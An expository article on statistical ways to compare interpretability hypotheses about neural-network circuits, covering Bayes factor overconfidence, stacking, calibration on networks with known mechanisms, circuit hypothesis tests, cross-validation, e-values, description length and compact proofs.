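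Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the problem in published work. They resampled the data from a well-known economics paper 1,000 times. The paper had compared nine versions of a model of the economy, and one version had a probability of 0.99. In 35% of the resampled datasets, one version had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

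Oelrich and colleagues also reanalysed the speech scans that Penny and colleagues had used to compare families of brain-circuit models. The original data gave a probability of 1.00 that sound enters only through the posterior temporal region. When they resampled the 25 people, a non-negligible share of the resampled datasets gave conclusive evidence for an anterior region instead.

To explain such reversals, they derived how much a log Bayes factor varies between datasets when both hypotheses are linear regressions with the same assumed error variance $\sigma^2$:

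$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{S}{\sigma^2} + \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2}K$$

Here $\sigma_*^2$ is the true error variance, $S$ is the sum of squared differences between the two hypotheses' best predictions, and $K$ measures the flexibility they don't share. Overconfidence is therefore most likely when the hypotheses' predictions differ greatly, when each hypothesis has its own adjustable details, or when the assumed error variance is too small.

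The formula gives a rough check on the earlier comparison of two circuits on 500 prompts, where the log Bayes factor was 25 nats. If the circuits' predictions typically differ by 0.5 logits, the error variance is 0.4 and there are no fitted parameters, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor is about 18 nats. A new set of 500 prompts would then favour the other circuit about 8% of the time, even if all prompts were independent. Resampling the templates and recomputing the factor would show how often the same circuit wins.

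An error model that is too complicated seems safer than one that is too simple. Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, re-examined simulations of evolutionary trees. The posterior probabilities were much too large when the model was too simple, but only slightly too small when it was too complicated. Morrison argues that they were slightly too large even when the model was exactly right.

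### When the evidence favours the worse predictor

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes a wrong likelihood as somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. This reasoning applies to estimates but not to Bayes factors, which can favor a wrong hypothesis over a right one because of a poor prior.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with an exact answer. The data were 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves with nine frequencies, and the paper compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three. The nine-frequency model includes the true curve and fitted it much better. But the wrong, three-frequency model had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 against 28.9, a difference of about 25 nats.

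The bigger model predicted the first few points badly because its prior allowed all nine frequencies to be equally large, when the true high-frequency waves were tiny. After about 50 points, it predicted new ones better than the smaller model. But the marginal likelihood adds up the scores for all the points, so the early losses kept the bigger model behind until the total included 297 points. With a prior that favored smaller high-frequency waves, it made nearly the same predictions after 50 points as it had with the original prior, and it had the higher marginal likelihood.

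Lotfi and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in Bayes factors. They consider the marginal likelihood the right tool for testing fixed hypotheses, such as general relativity against its rivals as an explanation of Mercury's orbit, but only loosely related to how well a model will predict after training. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) similarly argues that the prior determines which kind of complexity the marginal likelihood penalises, and that penalty may not suit the task.

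They also ranked 25 image classifiers by approximate marginal likelihood. With a narrow prior on the weights, classifiers with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. As the prior widened, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the width hardly affected accuracy. Choosing a separate prior width for each layer by maximising the marginal likelihood made the correlation positive again. This is somewhat reassuring about the probing scores of Immer and colleagues, who also tuned their priors, but Lotfi and colleagues found no general rule for how many widths to tune.

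As a partial remedy, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the scores for the first $m-1$ observations:

$$\ln p(D_{\ge m}\mid D_{<m},H)=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\ln p(D_i\mid D_{<i},H)$$

The early observations then only update the prior, much like the training sample in an intrinsic Bayes factor.

The machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch replied in *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. Kirsch had found that the code behind one of the image-classifier results computed an ordinary loss on held-out images instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the code and got qualitatively the same result. They pointed out that the error affected one panel of one figure and that most of their experiments used exact calculations.

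Kirsch still doubts that the new score improves on held-out loss, which correlated better with test accuracy when both averaged over sampled weights. In Kirsch's own test, a linear regression with 64 inputs, every score picked the wrong model at some sample sizes. These objections weaken the case for the new score much more than the case against the marginal likelihood, since the wave example doesn't depend on the classifiers.

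However, *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation, uses a marginal likelihood to bound the test error of a classifier drawn from the posterior. Its prior is over the functions that a very wide network computes, so the number of weights has no direct effect. The negative correlations may therefore come partly from the Laplace approximation, which penalises every weight and covers only one of the posterior's many peaks.

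A correct account of a mechanism can score lower than a wrong one if its priors on head effects are vague and the wrong account's are narrow. A researcher can check for this by plotting the log score of each hypothesis prompt by prompt. If the hypothesis with the lower total score predicts the later prompts better, its prior is a likely cause of the lower total.

### Adding "none of the above"

The obvious defence against omitted hypotheses is to add one that covers everything else. This is easy for the coin, where the catch-all can treat every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It gives 520 heads in 1,000 flips a probability of 1/1,001, and the Bayes factor favours it over the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.6 by about 19,000 to 1.

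The hypothesis "the network does something else" has no such formula, because it doesn't specify any predictions and nobody can list all possible mechanisms or give them prior weights. A researcher could instead use a statistical catch-all that gives each type of intervention its own unknown rate of changed answers. With ten types of intervention and 100 prompts for each, the BIC penalty for those rates is 23 nats. If the catch-all still scores higher than a circuit, the circuit is missing something systematic. A circuit that scores higher may still be wrong, because the catch-all makes only weak predictions.

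Adding a specific omitted hypothesis works better when someone can think of one. Biologists have tried adding a tree in which several species split at the same moment, which corresponds to adding the fair coin. Yang and Zhu accept that this removes the paradox, but such trees may be biologically implausible, and the results become very sensitive to the prior.

Experiments can also suggest hypotheses to add. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice in which both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that each half can maintain the plan and restore the other. A comparison limited to "each half works alone" and "the halves are redundant copies" would have left out the possibility that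 one half restores the other.

### Checking the winner's predictions

A predictive check tests whether the winning hypothesis could plausibly have produced the data. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should give about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, with a standard deviation of 15. The observed 520 is more than five standard deviations too low, so the hypothesis fails the check despite its odds of 11 million to 1.

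*Stochastic Bayes factors* (Egidi and Ntzoufras, 2026) applies the same idea to the Bayes factor. It simulates new datasets from each fitted hypothesis, computes the factor for each dataset, and checks whether the observed factor is typical. If the chance of heads were 0.6, the log Bayes factor over 0.4 should be around 81 nats, give or take 13, but the observed value is 16. That value would be even more surprising if the chance were 0.4, so neither hypothesis is compatible with the data.

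Simulating from a hypothesis can also test whether the software works, but passing that test doesn't show that the hypothesis is realistic. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports an analysis of horseflies that correctly recovered nearly all its parameters from its own simulations. But a predictive check on the real data showed that its model of how the evolutionary tree grows was wrong.

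One such check is unusually easy for neural networks because the full network's output probabilities are available. For hypotheses that predict those outputs, a researcher can measure each circuit's divergence from the network directly, instead of only the difference between two circuits' divergences. Reporting that circuit A diverges by 0.010 nats per prompt and circuit B by 0.011 is much more informative than reporting a log Bayes factor of 100. The check should include interventions that the researcher didn't use to choose the circuit. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving from each hypothesis which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

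### Tempering and stacking

Tempering raises the likelihood to a fixed power $\eta$ below 1, which deliberately changes the Bayes factor. Thermodynamic integration also uses powers below 1, but only as intermediate steps in computing the ordinary marginal likelihood. When two circuits are fully specified, tempering multiplies their log Bayes factor by $\eta$, so a power of 0.01 reduces 100 nats to 1.

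A fixed power only delays the problem, since 100 times as many prompts would bring back the 100 nats. One solution is to let the power shrink as the data grow:

$$\eta = \frac{a}{a+n}$$

The data then count for at most $a$ observations. If $a$ is 1,000, the expected log Bayes factor between circuits A and B is at most 1 nat. The researcher has to choose $a$, which means deciding what difference in divergence is too small to matter. A tempered likelihood is also not a probability of the data, so comparisons between hypotheses with different error variances need extra care.

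Averaging the posterior over many resampled versions of the data, a proposal mentioned by Oelrich and colleagues, has a similar effect. For the 520 heads, it gives the hypothesis of 0.6 a probability of about 90%, which is still too high for a wrong hypothesis but much less misleading.

Stacking replaces model probabilities with the weights $w_k$ that make the best combined prediction:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},H_k)$$

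Stacking predicts each observation $y_i$ from all the others, $y_{-i}$, as in cross-validation, and its weights add up to 1. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which discusses stacking for Bayesian neural networks, describes a way to estimate these predictions without refitting the model each time. For the coin, stacking gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.6, and a weight of 0.4 to the other hypothesis, because that mixture predicts heads 52% of the time. With exactly 500 heads, the weights would be equal.

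Stacking can therefore keep weight on more than one hypothesis as the data grow. But its weights are not probabilities that a mechanism is correct. The coin is neither a 0.4 coin nor a 0.6 coin, and it doesn't switch between the two. Likewise, equal weights for two circuits would not show that the network uses both.

### Calibration on networks with known mechanisms

Unlike researchers in most sciences, interpretability researchers can check how often a Bayes factor is misleading, because they can build networks with known mechanisms. For example, Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to implement specified circuits.

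A calibration study could use them as follows:

1. Collect many networks in which each of several mechanisms appears equally often.
2. Fix the error model, the parameter priors and the list of interventions in advance.
3. Compute the Bayes factor between the true mechanism and a rival for each network.
4. Group the results by the size of the factor, and count how often the favoured mechanism is the true one.

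A Bayes factor of 10 should favour the true mechanism in 10 of 11 cases, or 91%. *Computing Bayes factors for evidence-accumulation models using Warp-III bridge sampling* points out that a limited dataset can reasonably favour a hypothesis other than the one that generated it. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* reports that the probabilities of simulated evolutionary trees are well calibrated on average when the priors match the conditions that produced the data.

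With about 90 networks whose Bayes factors are near 10, we could estimate the success rate to within about 3 percentage points. Testing a factor of 100 would take many more networks, since even 1,000 comparisons should produce only about ten errors. The networks have to be different because more prompts on the same network would mostly repeat the same mistake.

The results could also set the tempering power. If factors of 1,000 favoured the true mechanism only 80% of the time, the correct odds would be 4 to 1, and a power of 0.2 would reduce 1,000 to about 4. The researchers should then repeat the study with the true mechanism left off the list, to see how often a wrong one is still favoured by a large factor and whether predictive checks show that it is wrong.

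Geng and colleagues did something similar for faithfulness scores. They repeated their comparison of equally sized circuits on ten InterpBench networks, altering each known circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. It misranked an altered circuit against the known one in up to 9.3% of cases.

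When activations were replaced with zeros, the error rate for comparisons with the known circuit reached 77% on one task. On another it was 72%, and the wrongly preferred circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues also selected 100 persistent errors and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the original network's activations. A Bayes factor computed from the same interventions could favor the same wrong circuits unless its error model accounts for how the replacements disturb the circuit.

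This study tested whether a score picks the better circuit, but faithfulness scores don't include probabilities that it could check. It is unclear whether anyone has run the corresponding test on Bayes factors. Even a good result might not hold for GPT-2, which may have more redundancy than the networks tested.

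## What can be used instead of a Bayes factor?

A Bayes factor for two circuits requires an error model, parameter priors and a list of hypotheses that includes a good one. Other methods don't need all of these, but most are used to answer a narrower question than how strongly the data favour one mechanism over another.

### Hypothesis tests on circuits

A significance test asks whether the data would be surprising if a null hypothesis were true, so it needs no prior. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed such tests for circuits. Three of them check properties that an ideal circuit would have:

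- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should do the task as well as the full network, so each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The circuit fails if the data rule out a share between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full network's scores.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the added connections. A circuit connection is unnecessary if the data rule out that its removal has a larger effect than 90% of these irrelevant removals.

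They tested six circuits, two of them from transformers compiled with Tracr. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The percentages show how often the circuit outscored the full network.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass | Pass |
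| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Pass, but disputed |
| Name task, GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Year task, GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The Docstring result is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent. According to the main text, the circuit passed the minimality test. According to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of the Docstring connections differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

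Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no violation, and small experiments detect few violations. With 20 prompts, a circuit that did worse than the full network on 16 of them would still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss real failures. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, which may have helped the induction circuit pass the independence test. To get positive evidence of equivalence, a researcher should reverse the test, so that a circuit passes only if the data rule out a large difference.

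Shi and colleagues also developed more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, which in practice means beating 96 of 100 sampled circuits. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, while the induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

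The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the Docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the network. On the name and year tasks, replacing the activations of the whole network did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit by this damage alone.

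These tests can show that a circuit isn't an arbitrary piece of the network. They can also show how to improve it. For example, about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and half of those in the year circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. But the tests can't be used to choose between two good circuits for the same task, since both would probably beat random circuits.

### Does the circuit belong to this task?

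If a network can no longer add after a researcher removes a circuit, the circuit might do addition or something that every task needs. Both hypotheses predict the failure, so results on addition alone give a Bayes factor near 1 between them. To distinguish them, the researcher also has to test the network on other tasks with the circuit removed.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this test on six tasks and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they selected the 10% of the network's parts with the highest estimated influence. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts. They then removed the circuit and measured the effect on 200 other prompts.

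When the parts were whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, the circuits were consistent, with the task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of the parts selected for a single prompt. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, this gap rose to 29.4 points, but the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a prompt. A second search method gave the same overall pattern.

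The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, while the first method's circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. The search method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did, which is further evidence that discovered circuits vary with the researcher's settings.

Low specificity rules out the claim that a circuit is *the* addition circuit, but the circuit may still be useful. Li and Subramani suggest that networks may reuse general machinery across tasks, and that this machinery is worth studying.

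### Testing against randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotional content. Some places passed by chance because the analysis tested so many without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and proposes a similar control for neural networks. Researchers run their whole method on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights, then count how often a random copy gets a score $T_b$ at least as good as the trained network's score $T$:

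$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small experiment can reach the usual 5% threshold. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099.

Comparing a trained network with randomised copies changes the interpretation of some probing results. Probes for parts of speech beat a simple baseline at every layer of BERT, but only the middle layers did significantly better than randomised copies. In a small Pythia model, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38%, and the trained network's final layers clearly beat that. So the network's layers had learned something about geography, but much of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

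What the test shows depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the other layers tests whether those layers add anything. Partly trained networks can show when a structure appeared. None of these controls can distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than they fit random networks, and the paper calls passing such a test a low bar.

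### Predicting held-out data

Cross-validation compares hypotheses by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. In the simplest form, a researcher leaves out one prompt, uses the others to fit the details that a hypothesis leaves open, and records the log probability that the fitted hypothesis assigns to the result on the missing prompt. The researcher repeats this for every prompt and adds up the log probabilities to get the hypothesis's total score.

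Vague priors do much less harm here than in a Bayes factor. The table illustrates this with the head whose removal lowered the logit difference by 0.25 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. It compares "some effect" with "no effect", in nats, for two priors on the effect.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Log Bayes factor for an effect | Held-out score difference |
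|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 0.79 | 2.13 |
| 10 logits | −1.48 | 2.12 |

Widening the prior reverses the Bayes factor but changes the held-out difference by only 0.01 nats. The marginal likelihood includes early predictions that depend mostly on the prior, but each prediction in cross-validation uses 99 results, which are enough to estimate the effect well under either prior.

The disadvantage is that cross-validation can never strongly support the simpler hypothesis. For large samples, the difference in this example is approximately

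$$\frac{z^2}{2} - 1$$

where $z$ is the estimated effect in standard errors. Even when the estimate is exactly zero, "no effect" leads by only 1 nat, however many prompts there are. If there is truly no effect, cross-validation still prefers "some effect" about 16% of the time. The Bayes factor for "no effect" would usually keep growing with the sample. Held-out scores also can't be turned into odds, because each result helps to predict the others. Stacking uses the same scores to weight the hypotheses' predictions.

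The researcher should leave out whole templates, because a circuit fitted to 49 prompts from a template can easily predict the fiftieth. Leaving out types of intervention is even more useful for mechanism hypotheses. A circuit fitted to results from removing single heads could be tested on removing pairs, or on swapping activations between prompts. Two circuits that predict ordinary prompts equally well may differ a lot on these interventions.

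Held-out data matter even more when an automated system proposes the hypotheses. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, an AI agent writes down which result would support or refute its hypothesis, runs the intervention, and revises the hypothesis if it fails. With the best of four language models, the agent correctly described the overall task of 83% of 84 small circuits. But an agent that can keep revising will sometimes find a wrong hypothesis that passes its tests, so the final version needs a test on new data.

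### E-values

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis and limits how often a true null gets rejected. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define it as a number $E$, computed from the data, that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 under every distribution $P$ that the null allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E] \le 1 \quad\text{for every } P \text{ in } H_0$$

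An e-value $E$ can be interpreted as the payout of a bet. A ticket costs 1 dollar and pays $E$ dollars. If the null is true, the buyer can't expect a profit, so a large payout suggests that the null is false. Under the null, the probability of a payout of 20 or more is at most 1/20, since otherwise the average payout would exceed 1. Rejecting the null when $E$ is at least 20 therefore keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5%.

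A Bayes factor against a simple null is always an e-value. If $p_0$ is the probability of the data under the null and $p_1$ is the marginal likelihood of the alternative, its average under the null is

$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_x p_1(x) = 1$$

For the 14 hits in 20 prompts, the e-value against the coin toss is 1.3, far below the 20 needed to reject it. Rejection would require 17 hits, compared with 15 in an ordinary two-sided test. The maximised ratio of 5.2 is not an e-value, because its average under the coin toss is 6.3 and an e-value's average can be at most 1.

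E-values are stricter, but they let researchers continue an inconclusive experiment. Suppose the researcher tests 20 more prompts because the first result was unclear, and 16 of them change in the predicted direction. The e-value for all 40 prompts is 32, which is enough to reject the coin toss. The 5% limit still holds, even though the researcher chose to continue after seeing the first result. An ordinary p-value would lose its guarantee here. E-values are therefore attractive for interpretability, where extra prompts are easy to run and researchers may be tempted to add a few.

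A small e-value is usually not evidence for the null, whereas a Bayes factor between two fully specified hypotheses can be evidence for either one. Chugg and colleagues point out that a ticket that always pays exactly $1 is a valid bet against the null, but it pays the same however false the null is.

#### Composite nulls

Most mechanism hypotheses are composite, and *E-values* (2019) explains that a Bayes factor against a composite hypothesis need not be an e-value. An e-value's average under the null must be at most 1 for every setting of the details the null leaves open. A Bayes factor's average is 1 if those details are drawn from the prior, but it can be higher for a particular setting.

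Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, solve this by letting the researcher use any prior for the alternative, then choosing the prior for the null that brings the null's predictions as close as possible to the alternative's, measured by KL divergence. The Bayes factor with this pair of priors is an e-value. Many Bayesians would object that the null's prior no longer expresses anyone's beliefs, and Grünwald and colleagues concede that the method may feel "un-Bayesian".

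Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan proposed in *Universal Inference* (2019), needs no priors. The researcher splits the data into two parts, fits the alternative's details to $D_1$, and computes a likelihood ratio on $D_0$:

$$E = \frac{p(D_0\mid\hat\theta_1)}{\max_{\theta\in H_0}p(D_0\mid\theta)}, \qquad \hat\theta_1 \text{ fitted to } D_1$$

The null is fitted to $D_0$, while the alternative is chosen without using $D_0$. Suppose the null is that at most half of the answers change in the predicted direction, and that 7 of the 10 answers in each half of the 20 prompts do so. The first half gives the alternative a rate of 0.7. On the second half, $D_0$, the null's best-fitting rate is 0.5. The data in $D_0$ are 2.3 times as probable at a rate of 0.7 as at 0.5, so the e-value is 2.3.

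Universal inference doesn't need the regularity conditions that ordinary likelihood ratio tests rely on, which fail in models with flat directions, such as neural networks. For two circuits with unspecified head effects, it would also avoid the dispute over how wide the priors should be. But it can have lower power because the threshold can be very conservative, as Strieder and Drton (2022) note in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*. The loss of power isn't always large. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) proves that in those models, where the regularity conditions also fail, the split test has the same detection rate as the classical likelihood ratio test. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes a more powerful version that multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, but two researchers with the same data could then reach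 different conclusions.

Both approaches still need a likelihood. Some e-values don't, such as those in *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026). If a faithfulness score $s_i$ always lies between 0 and 1, a simple e-value against the claim that its average is at most $m$ is

$$E = \prod_i \big[1+\lambda(s_i-m)\big], \qquad 0\le\lambda\le \frac1m$$

The researcher chooses the stake $\lambda$ in advance. With $m = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a score of 0.7 multiplies the e-value by 1.2, so 17 such scores in a row bring it to 22. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, which is a big advantage for networks. It requires independent scores, so the researcher should place one bet per template.

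Interpretability researchers seem to have made little use of e-values. The nearest example is probably *Testing semantic importance via betting* (2024), a paper on which concepts matter to a model's predictions. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) cites it. No one seems to have published an e-value test of a circuit, although the faithfulness bet above would be easy to run.

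### Description length

Description length turns the choice of an explanation into a compression problem. The best explanation $H$ is the one that gives the shortest total message:

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the explanation. Researchers have used the same idea to score representations with probes. Here the data would be measurements on the network.

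Under the coin-toss account, it takes 20 bits to record which of the 20 prompts were hits. Under the copying claim, we first have to encode the hit rate. If the rate can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, this takes 3.5 bits, and the data then take 17.6 bits at a rate of 0.7. The total is 21.1 bits, so the coin-toss account gives the shorter description. If the rate can only be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, encoding it takes 1.6 bits, the total falls to 19.4 bits and the copying claim gives the shorter description.

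The choice of code therefore has the same role as the choice of parameter prior. For comparison, averaging over all rates gives a code length of 19.6 bits.

Chugg and colleagues show that if the researcher does fix the code in advance, a code that is $k$ bits shorter than the null's own code gives an e-value of $2^k$. Saving about 4.3 bits is therefore enough to reject the null at the 5% level. In one of their examples, an ordinary file compressor shortens the output of a random number generator. This is strong evidence that the output isn't random, but the compressor doesn't explain how the generator works.

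The choice of data matters too. The shortest description of a network's answers to an XOR task is "XOR", which does not specify which neurons compute it. To compare mechanisms, the message has to include activations or the results of interventions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a practical use of description length with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge simplicity by how few features are active at once, which often makes a bigger dictionary look better. Description length also counts the bits needed to name each active feature, which is 10 bits in a dictionary of about 1,000 features and 20 bits in one of about a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this gives a principled way to choose dictionary size and discourages splitting one feature into many.

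### Compact proofs

The compact proofs method, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an explanation helps prove something about the network. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the researcher turns the explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy and a short proof, meaning one that takes little computation to check.

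Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Running it on every input proves its exact accuracy without explaining how it works, but takes 16.8 million runs. If the network works by comparing numbers in pairs, a proof that uses this explanation might need to check only the 4,096 possible pairs and bound the effect of everything else. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

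A proved bound needs no prior or error model, and a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, even in parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and the explanation leaves out 20 small effects of up to 0.2 logits each. Together they could reduce that lead by 4 logits, so the proof fails for that input. If their signs were independent and random, they would typically add up to less than 1 logit, and the network would nearly always be right.

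Larger networks have many more such effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs very promising but say that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. The method also measures both proven accuracy and proof length, with no fixed rule for weighing one against the other. If one explanation gives a long proof of 90% accuracy and another gives a short proof of 80%, the researcher has to decide whether accuracy or brevity matters more.

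### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long proposed criteria for good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt several of these criteria to interpretability, partly because two groups had published contradictory explanations of the same algorithmic task and there was no agreed way to choose between them.

Their Bayesian virtues include the prior probability of an explanation and its accuracy, which they define as the probability of the data under the explanation. For a composite hypothesis, this is the marginal likelihood. They split its logarithm into two parts, descriptiveness and co-explanation:

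$$\ln p(x\mid H) = \underbrace{\sum_i \ln p(x_i\mid H)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(x\mid H)}{\prod_i p(x_i\mid H)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}$$

Descriptiveness scores an explanation on each observation separately, while co-explanation is higher when the explanation connects them. In the 20-prompt example, the copying claim and the coin toss both give each prompt, considered alone, a 50% chance of a hit, so their descriptiveness is the same. But under the copying claim, hits on some prompts make hits on others more likely, which gives it a co-explanation of 0.25 nats. The coin toss has none, so the copying claim's whole log Bayes factor comes from co-explanation.

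Other virtues on the list go beyond fit to the current data. Fruitfulness is success on new data, much like a held-out score. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it would make it fit worse or become more complicated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification and general laws, and judge that circuit research does poorly on both because it usually studies one circuit at a time. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) addresses part of this problem by translating circuits into logical descriptions, which can be used to check whether one claim is a more general version of another.

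The explanatory virtues are a useful checklist for researchers, who can use them to check whether a circuit makes testable predictions and helps explain related tasks. They are less useful for settling a dispute because they have no weights and they overlap. Accuracy and the prior already determine the posterior odds, so someone who also adds points for an explanation being hard to vary counts fit and simplicity twice. Simplicity also has several definitions, which can rank the same explanations differently.

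### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this circuit better than an arbitrary part of the network? | Sufficiency and partial necessity tests | The random circuits are a fair comparison |
| Does the circuit match the ideal of a complete, minimal mechanism? | Equivalence, independence and minimality tests | There are enough prompts to detect a failure |
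| Does the circuit belong to this task in particular? | Specificity test | The comparison tasks need different mechanisms |
| Would the same method find this in an untrained network? | Randomised-network control | The randomisation removes only what the claim is about |
| Which explanation predicts new prompts and interventions better? | Cross-validation | The held-out groups are independent and resemble the cases of interest |
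| Can we reject a particular hypothesis while still collecting data? | E-value | The null gives a likelihood or limits an average, and each bet is fixed before its result |
| Which explanation compresses the measurements most? | Description length | Everyone accepts the code |
| What does the explanation let us guarantee about the network? | Compact proof | The network is small and the set of inputs is stated |
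| What is missing from an explanation that already fits? | Explanatory virtues | Researchers agree on which virtues matter |
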